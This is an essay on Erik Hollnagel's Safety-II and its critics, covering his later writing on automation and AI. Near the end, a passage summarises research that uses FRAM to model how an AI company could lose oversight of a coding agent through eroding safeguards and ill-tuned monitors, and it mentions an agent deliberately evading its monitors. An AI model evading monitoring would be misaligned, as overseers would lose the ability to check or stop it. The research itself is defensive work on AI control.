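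Another difficulty with the definitions is that "as many things as possible go right" and "as few things as possible go wrong" are the same goal if every event counts as right or wrong and the number of events stays the same. Each extra success is then one fewer failure. The goals differ when the amount of work changes. If an airport doubles its flights at a constant accident rate, it has twice as many successes and twice as many accidents, so it has become safer by the first definition and more dangerous by the second.

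Hollnagel also defined Safety-II as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so he could reply that it is an ability rather than a count. But he and his co-authors had presented counting successes as an advantage. They argued that a perfectly safe organisation has no accidents to measure and so cannot show that its efforts worked, whereas it can always point to its successes. In their own example, however, the improvement is easier to see in the failures, because preventing the one remaining failure would cut failures by 100 per cent and raise successes by only 0.01 per cent.

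### Nurses, trolleys and work-as-done

Work-as-imagined is how managers and designers think people carry out a task, and work-as-done is how people actually carry it out. In the PSNet interview, Hollnagel illustrated the difference with studies from Australia. Nurses there were supposed to take computers and equipment everywhere on trolleys, but they could not take the trolleys into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they found workarounds. He added that the regulations sometimes contradict each other.

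An auditor who checks the nurses' work against the trolley rule will record a breach, and a manager may respond with a reminder or more training. Neither would help, because a nurse cannot both take the trolley everywhere and keep it out of a sterile room. Someone who watches the nurses work would see the conflict and could change the equipment or the rule. Hollnagel thought staff could also be wrong about managers' work, because everyone knows their own job but has to imagine other people's.

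Comparing planned work with actual work is the most useful part of Safety-II and the least dependent on the rest. A hospital can compare its rules with how staff work on the wards without accepting Safety-II's claims about emergence or its definition of safety. The idea is also not very new. The Risø group was observing operators at work in the 1970s, and other specialists had studied the gap between planned and actual work since the 1960s.

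### What Safety-II asks an organisation to do

Hollnagel's publisher quotes a reviewer who called the 2014 book "not a handbook for Safety-II management". The sequel, *Safety-II in Practice: Developing the Resilience Potentials* (2018), was meant to be more practical. In it, Hollnagel asks organisations to assess and strengthen their abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate.

The 2015 white paper advises hospitals more directly. It recommends that safety staff study both what goes well and what goes badly, and choose events more for their frequency than their severity. For example, a hospital would investigate an operation on the wrong leg but also examine the routine it follows before every operation. The paper also recommends that staff get paid time to discuss their work and that everyone stay alert to the possibility of failure.

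Managers should also treat this time as an investment in productivity. Money spent on preventing accidents may look wasted if no accident happens, whereas money spent on improving everyday work benefits the organisation either way. Leveson objects that preventing accidents also raises productivity. She cites an early study by a group that included the main American engineering societies. The study covered 20 industries and more than 50 billion hours of exposure, and found that production rose as safety rose.

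Hollnagel tried out the advice about discussion in a Swedish pilot study, in which staff met briefly every day to talk about their work, using a structured format for both the discussion and the record of it. In a 2019 interview, shortly before a Resilient Health Care meeting in Japan where the results were due to appear, he said that the pilot "seemed to work very well". He gave no figures and mentioned no comparison group to support this impression. He expected staff to understand their colleagues better and become more efficient, and was sure that patients would become healthier, but warned that the benefits would not be measurable within two weeks or two months.

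### Leveson: Safety-I as a straw man

In 2020 Nancy Leveson, Hollnagel's co-editor on the 2006 book, published a critique of Safety-II more than a hundred pages long. She worked only from his 2014 and 2018 books, so as not to hold him responsible for his followers' writing. Her main charge is that he invented the view he argues against. She wrote that in 40 years of safety engineering she had never met an engineer who believed that designers can foresee and prevent everything, yet the 2014 book attributes this belief to standard accident analysis and risk assessment.

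She supports the charge with history. Under American safety standards published in 1914, engineers were already supposed to identify hazards and then remove them by design. The US Air Force learned the same lesson after four of its 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. There were no pilots to blame, and investigators found problems in design and management. By 1966 the Defense Department required contractors to run System Safety programmes, which start looking for hazards when a project is still a concept.

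According to Leveson, Hollnagel had confused this work with workplace safety, which tries to stop employees from hurting themselves and has often blamed them when they do. She thinks he describes that field well. She also concedes that health care has put much of its effort into investigating events after they happen, using methods that are not very sophisticated. She is less generous in her 2026 restatement, where she writes that Safety-I has never been the prevailing approach in any industry, "including healthcare".

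Hollnagel's description therefore fits hospitals, where he was working, better than it fits missile design. But Lawton (2018), in *It Ain’t What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argues that nobody should dismiss Safety-I just because some strategies adopted in its name depart from the systems thinking it started with.

Hollnagel came closest to answering Leveson in texts he had already published. Both white papers say that safety management under Safety-I starts from either an accident or a recognised risk, and that it includes identifying hazards to eliminate or contain them. So he had not reduced the older approach to accident investigation. But his comparison table calls Safety-I "reactive", even though an engineer who removes a hazard from a drawing is not reacting to an accident.

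### Whether success can define safety

Leveson's second major objection is that "goes right" and "goes wrong" have no clear meaning. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting the surrounding land, and a flight can arrive late without endangering anyone. Increasing the number of things that go right may therefore not improve safety, and one cannot define "right" for safety without first specifying which harms to avoid.

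She adds that a good outcome may be luck. An operator can do something dangerous every day without an accident because the other conditions needed to cause one have not yet occurred. An observer who studies only successes could easily record a skipped identity check as a clever adjustment. To see the risk, the observer has to know that blood samples get mislabelled, which people learn by studying failures.

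The white papers partly allow for this. They warn against confirmation bias, tell managers to stay sensitive to failure and observe that many bad outcomes come from shortcuts that build up under poor supervision. This advice is sensible, but managers can follow it only by keeping a list of what could go wrong. Leveson's objection is valid against the definition of Safety-II but much weaker against the advice.

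The two also disagree about constraint. The white papers state that safety "cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". Leveson gives the lock on a cockpit door as a counterexample. It keeps attackers out, and although on the Germanwings flight it also kept out anyone who could have stopped a suicidal pilot, she considers an attack much more likely. Interlocks, which stop a machine from starting until a maintenance task is finished, have usefully constrained normal work for a century. Elsewhere, the 2015 paper refers to managing variability "rather than just constraining it", which leaves room for locks and interlocks and is more defensible.

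Hollnagel's most general defence is that Safety-I and Safety-II are "two complementary views of safety" and should be combined. Leveson found this frustrating, because he spends most of the 2014 book's 200 pages attacking existing practice before recommending that people continue it. She also quotes a passage from the 2018 book in which he departs from this position, saying that efforts to prevent things from going wrong should "be replaced by" efforts to ensure that everything goes well. A hospital that followed this advice would take a much greater risk than one that followed the white paper.

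### Safety-III

Leveson calls her own approach Safety-III to fit Hollnagel's numbering, although she says it extends the System Safety of the 1950s. She added it to his comparison table. The main entries are below, in shortened form.

| | Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it | Safety-II | Safety-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right | Freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable |
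| Why accidents happen | Something fails or malfunctions | Things happen in the same way whatever the outcome | Control over a hazard is inadequate |
| People | Mainly a liability | A resource for flexibility | Flexible if the design allows it |
| Variability | Prevent it as far as possible | Monitor and manage it | Design the system so that variation is safe |

Designers following Safety-III first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they try to make it occur less often, then to stop it from causing an accident, and finally to limit the damage. *Safe by design* (2020), a post on the software engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, distinguishes this approach from resilience engineering because Leveson ultimately attributes every accident to design error.

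She wants to keep human flexibility, but complains that Safety-II relies on it without addressing whether the system permits it. At Fukushima, she writes, the tsunami flooded the basement housing the electrical supply the operators needed, so their resourcefulness could not help. Operators need to see that a hazard exists, get accurate information in time and have some action available that will work. She credits a similar idea to Jens Rasmussen, Hollnagel's old colleague at Risø, who argued in 1987 that designers should make errors visible and reversible.

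The best evidence she offers for hazard control is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to stop submarines from flooding. Before the Navy lost the USS *Thresher* in 1963, it was losing a submarine every two or three years in peacetime. In the following 57 years, it lost no submarine that was in the programme. The record is striking, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the programme's effect from that of other changes in the same period.

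Few hazards in medicine are as simple as a leak in a submarine's hull. Leveson acknowledges that nobody engineers patients and that medical hazards conflict, since a treatment may harm a patient and so may withholding it. Her approach seems better for infusion pumps, drug labels and the sterile-room problem. When doctors must weigh one danger against another for a particular patient, design can settle less in advance, and Hollnagel's interest in how doctors make such decisions is more useful.

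### Cooper and the missing evidence

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, found no published, peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II or related approaches reduce injuries or improve safety. He wrote that, apart from FRAM, their advocates have no methods of their own and depend on those of Safety-I. If a company adopts the new ideas but keeps the old methods, and injuries then drop, nobody can tell which caused the drop.

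In his position paper, Cooper treats Safety-II together with two other movements, Human and Organizational Performance and Sidney Dekker's Safety Differently. Some of his criticism therefore applies to people other than Hollnagel. For example, he attacks Dekker's call for "safety anarchists" with evidence that formal safety structures halve the rate of fatal incidents in deep-sea fishing. Neither white paper proposes abolishing such structures.

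His most relevant evidence comes from the Australian construction industry, which since 1994 has used indicators that count the positive things a company does for safety. Researchers have rarely found reliable links between these indicators and injuries. But the indicators mostly measure management activity, such as the processes a company runs, rather than the everyday adjustments that interested Hollnagel.

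Cooper also argues that being right 99.9 per cent of the time is not good enough. In 2019, 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries at work, whereas a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would have meant 125,000 deaths. To him, the difference illustrates what attention to failure can achieve. But he chose the 0.1 per cent rate himself, and comparing it with the real figure does not show what kept that figure low. Hollnagel never proposed such a rate as a target. He used his own ratio to describe how much work safety managers overlook.

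Hollnagel's texts only partly address the question of evidence. Cooper himself quotes a 2012 statement in which Hollnagel and a co-author presented Safety-II as a new way of looking at events and denied that it was a separate discipline or practice. Patient Safety Learning's *Resilience engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities* (2026) summarises a largely favourable assessment by Mark Sujan and colleagues. It calls the contrast with Safety-I "contested" and similarly describes Hollnagel's contribution as a new way of seeing patient safety, not a set of prescribed interventions.

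Safety-II would not need a clinical trial if it were only a perspective, but Hollnagel also claimed that investing in it improves everyday performance even when no accident occurs, and that daily conversations make staff more efficient and patients healthier. Researchers could test the claim about conversations by comparing wards that hold them with wards that do not. If 10 per cent of patients suffer harm, then by the standard formula each group would need about 3,200 patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 8 per cent. The real number would be higher because patients on the same ward share staff, but a few large hospitals could still recruit enough patients within a year.

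## Writing on automation and artificial intelligence, and other late work

In the 2019 PSNet interview in which he described the nurses and their trolleys, Hollnagel also discussed what he called a fairly big scandal in Denmark. Health care managers had bought a very expensive record system and dismissed nearly all the secretaries because they expected doctors to dictate their notes into it. The system did not work as it should, efficiency did not improve, and about two years later the managers had to hire many secretaries back. Hollnagel did not name the system or give figures, and this account relies only on what he said.

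He blamed developers who sell standardised systems without understanding how hospitals work in practice. When such a system fails, someone patches it, and each imperfect patch creates problems that need more patches. He objected that people bought the technology too quickly, not that it was bad in itself. He turned his efficiency-thoroughness trade-off around, arguing that an organisation has to spend time being thorough now if it wants to be efficient later.

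### *The Many Meanings of AI*

Hollnagel's December 2021 article *The Many Meanings of AI* extended this complaint to automation in general. EUROCONTROL first published it in issue 33 of its magazine *HindSight*, dated winter 2021–2022.

The title comes from a joke from the 1980s, when companies first sold AI on a large scale under the name "expert systems". The initials meant "artificial intelligence" to academics, "anything impossible" to hackers, "anything invincible" to the defence world and "anything interesting" to marketing. Hollnagel preferred "amplified intelligence". He had worked on such systems himself, and Exaly's list of his papers, *Erik Hollnagel* (2024), includes two on decision support from 1987 and one on expert systems from 1991.

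Hollnagel's argument begins with tools that amplify human abilities, such as the lever for strength, the telescope for sight, writing for memory and the abacus for calculation. He thought amplification had worked well for physical abilities but less well for cognitive ones. He dated the problem to the mid-1940s, when engineers began to build partly self-controlling systems that were too fast and complicated for a person to manage unaided.

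Engineers often responded by substituting more technology for the operator. In 1951 Paul Fitts, an American psychologist writing about air traffic control, asked which functions people should perform and which machines should. In 2019 Hollnagel found almost the same thinking in the automation strategy of FABEC, a joint airspace organisation in central Europe, which wanted controllers to do what they are best at and leave routine work to machines.

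Hollnagel argued that people must remain in control at all times. He wrote that people, unlike machines, are aware of what they are doing and can imagine what may follow. In his view, anyone who hands a function to technology they do not fully understand therefore loses control of it, "gradually and irretrievably". Lisanne Bainbridge had pointed out in 1983 that a designer who tries to eliminate operators still leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate.

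Engineers then respond to each new difficulty with another technical fix. Because they deal with problems one at a time, nobody can see what all the fixes do together. Hollnagel borrowed the phrase "augmented ignorance" to describe this. He proposed using technology to support what people already do well. He reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence by 2040–50, and fears of uncontrollable technological growth, only as other people's views. He has made no known public statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI.

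### How much of the argument rests on evidence

Hollnagel gives no measurements to support his claim about cognitive abilities, and his own examples count against it, since writing is one of the most successful tools ever made. The 1940s control systems support a narrower point, that a machine can work too fast for the person supervising it to keep up.

He made the claim a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the AI systems of late 2026 make it hard to defend. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) say that AI companies now use agents to write software and carry out research.

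The argument that replacing people leads to a loss of control depends partly on how control is defined. If control requires awareness, machines cannot control anything, and whatever people hand over to them is immediately out of control. But Hollnagel and Woods had argued for years that control belongs to the joint cognitive system, meaning people and technology together. On that view, a pilot with an autopilot may control a flight better than a pilot without one, and only observation can show whether this is true. Control also does not require full understanding. Few drivers could explain how their anti-lock brakes work, but they keep control of the car because the brakes respond predictably.

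Hollnagel supports the factual part of his thesis mostly with other writers' judgements. He quotes Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, who wrote in 1980 that there was some reason to believe flight-deck automation "may have already passed its optimum point". Yet airliners had more automation in 2012, which was the airlines' safest year up to then. To support his thesis, Hollnagel needs a case in which people lose control even though the machine does its job. The Danish record system doesn't help much either, because those managers ran into trouble when the replacement worked badly.

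A closer case comes from experiments by researchers at Ohio State University, in which nurses assessed patients with the help of an AI prediction. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case, but that the algorithm's recommendation, shown as a solid red bar, overrode the explanations that came with it. The researchers write in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that the nurses did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. The nurses were still trying and had not consciously left the decision to the AI.

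This looks like the loss of control that Hollnagel feared, but it happened under roughly the arrangement he recommends, with the nurses still making the assessment and the software supporting them. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will stay in control just because a tool advises them instead of replacing them. It has to test the tool with staff, including on cases in which the tool is wrong.

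### Dividing the work between people and machines

Hollnagel had been writing about these questions for decades. Exaly lists a 1995 paper on human-centred automation and a 1999 paper on function allocation, or dividing work between people and machines. In 2000 he published another paper on function allocation with Andreas Bye. In a talk, *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) compared the main ways of dividing the work, using examples from air traffic management.

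Under the left-over principle, designers automate whatever they can and operators do the rest. Under the compensatory principle, which comes from Fitts, designers compare people with machines on abilities such as speed, memory and reasoning, and give each function to whichever is better at it. Hollnagel objected that nobody can describe these abilities without reference to the situation. He favoured complementarity, which means dividing the work so that people keep their skills and their control of the process.

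Hollnagel wanted the functions of people and machines to overlap deliberately, an arrangement he called function congruence. For example, an air traffic controller and a warning program might both be able to spot two aircraft on converging paths. The controller could then do this when traffic is light and leave it to the program when traffic is heavy. The drawback is that the employer has to keep people trained for work that a machine can usually do.

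The talk also separates noticing a problem from correcting it, which gives four possible arrangements.

| Who notices | Who corrects | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Operators stay involved | Overloaded operators may delay the system |
| People | Machine | Deviations get better correction | People depend on the automation and understand less |
| Machine | People | Less monotony | People depend on the automation and pay less attention |
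| Machine | Machine | Works well in the conditions designers planned for | People lose understanding and skills |

Hollnagel described the two mixed arrangements as amplifying human performance or attention, but both have drawbacks. The table is therefore more careful than the 2021 article and fits the nurse studies better.

Hollnagel gave people the job of anticipating events and machines the job of correcting deviations, because he saw humans as proactive and machines as reactive. This division describes a conventional autopilot well. It is less convincing as a guide to current AI, since an AI agent can plan and carry out a series of steps.

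### What other researchers have done with his methods

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to a coding agent that works on an AI company's own software. They modelled a generic company of this kind and asked how its staff might lose the ability to check, stop or reverse the agent's changes in time. They inferred the company's likely safeguards from public documents. They used two other methods, including one that Leveson helped to develop, to find gaps in the design of those safeguards, and FRAM to ask whether safeguards that work as designed could still gradually weaken through ordinary use.

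Their model has six functions, and one of them, setting policies and permissions, affects four of the others. Over several months, staff might grant a few exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. The researchers also found that monitoring tuned to one model may not suit its successor. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may merely confirm the explanation. As in Hollnagel's account of accidents, the system can fail without any single part failing.

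FRAM assumes that technology performs with little variation, an assumption Carlucci and colleagues had to override for an AI agent. Two other limits matter more. FRAM requires direct observation of work, but Carlucci's team had only published descriptions to work from, so nobody yet knows whether these patterns occur in a real company. The method also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent deliberately evading its monitors.

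Carlucci and colleagues had a language model suggest some of the patterns, and they advise readers to treat the results as candidates rather than a complete list. This caution is sensible, given the weaknesses Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had found in *Large language models powered system safety assessment* when they tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini could carry out a FRAM analysis unaided. Both models showed weaknesses, though ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the prompt better. Newer models may do better.

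Other researchers have changed the concept of the joint cognitive system more than Hollnagel has. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) presents a framework by Xu in which a person and an AI, such as a driver and the AI in a car, are two cognitive agents that collaborate under human leadership. In his 2023 talk, Hollnagel criticised treating human and machine as separate units that interact. Xu's framework keeps the term "joint cognitive system" but brings back some of the separation that Hollnagel and Woods had wanted to remove. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original concept, using one of Hollnagel's control models to analyse a flight crew and its automation as one system.

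### Synesis

The other main theme of Hollnagel's late work is that organisations should stop managing safety on its own. In *Synesis*, Hollnagel (2021) argued that organisations look at productivity, quality, safety and reliability separately, often from different departments, and proposed managing all four together. Synesis is his name for the interdependent priorities, perspectives and practices that an organisation needs to work as intended. The book traces the fragmented view to historical and psychological causes, then discusses how organisations manage change.

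At a British airline pilots' conference in February 2021, Hollnagel (2021) argued in *Safety not Enough* for combining safety, productivity and quality because all three depend on people and systems performing as required.

His 2023 talk gives a good example of what separate management can miss. An air traffic controller needs 4.7 seconds to clear an arriving flight in standard phrases, but 3.0 seconds with the clipped version that controllers actually use. With about 14 transmissions per arrival and 50 arrivals an hour, saving one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes an hour. At 4.7 seconds each, the transmissions would fill about 55 minutes of the hour, not counting the pilots' readbacks.

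An auditor who looks only at safety will record the clipped phrases as a breach of the phraseology rules, while a manager who looks only at capacity will see more landings. SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, had separate 2020 targets to triple capacity, make flying ten times safer, halve costs and cut environmental impact by 10 per cent. Hollnagel asked whether all four could be achieved together. With synesis, someone would at least have to consider the clipped phrases as a trade-off between safety and capacity, though it provides no way to decide how many misheard clearances to accept for the 11 minutes.

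*From Safety to Safely* offers a practical form of synesis. According to the bookseller's description, managing safety is a cost that at best avoids a loss, while managing safely can also bring in revenue. This overstates the difference if Leveson is right that ordinary accident prevention already raises production.

### Recent papers and latest known position

Hollnagel also continued to publish research with others. Exaly's entries for 2020 to 2022 include FRAM studies of offshore oil drilling, a grid for assessing resilience in emergency departments, an analysis of the United Kingdom's response to COVID-19 and the paper *A day when (Almost) nothing happened*. SKYbrary's page *Erik Hollnagel* lists him as professor emeritus, with more than 500 publications, including 28 books.

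His latest known engagement was a keynote at Lund University, scheduled for 12 June 2026 according to the programme in *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety*, edited by Woltjer and Bergström (2026). The previous day's sessions included a paper on whether Safety-II faced "epistemic authority or oblivion". In the same volume, Stéphane De Wolf, a graduate of the MSc programme, reports that FRAM appears for the first time in the safety management manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation.
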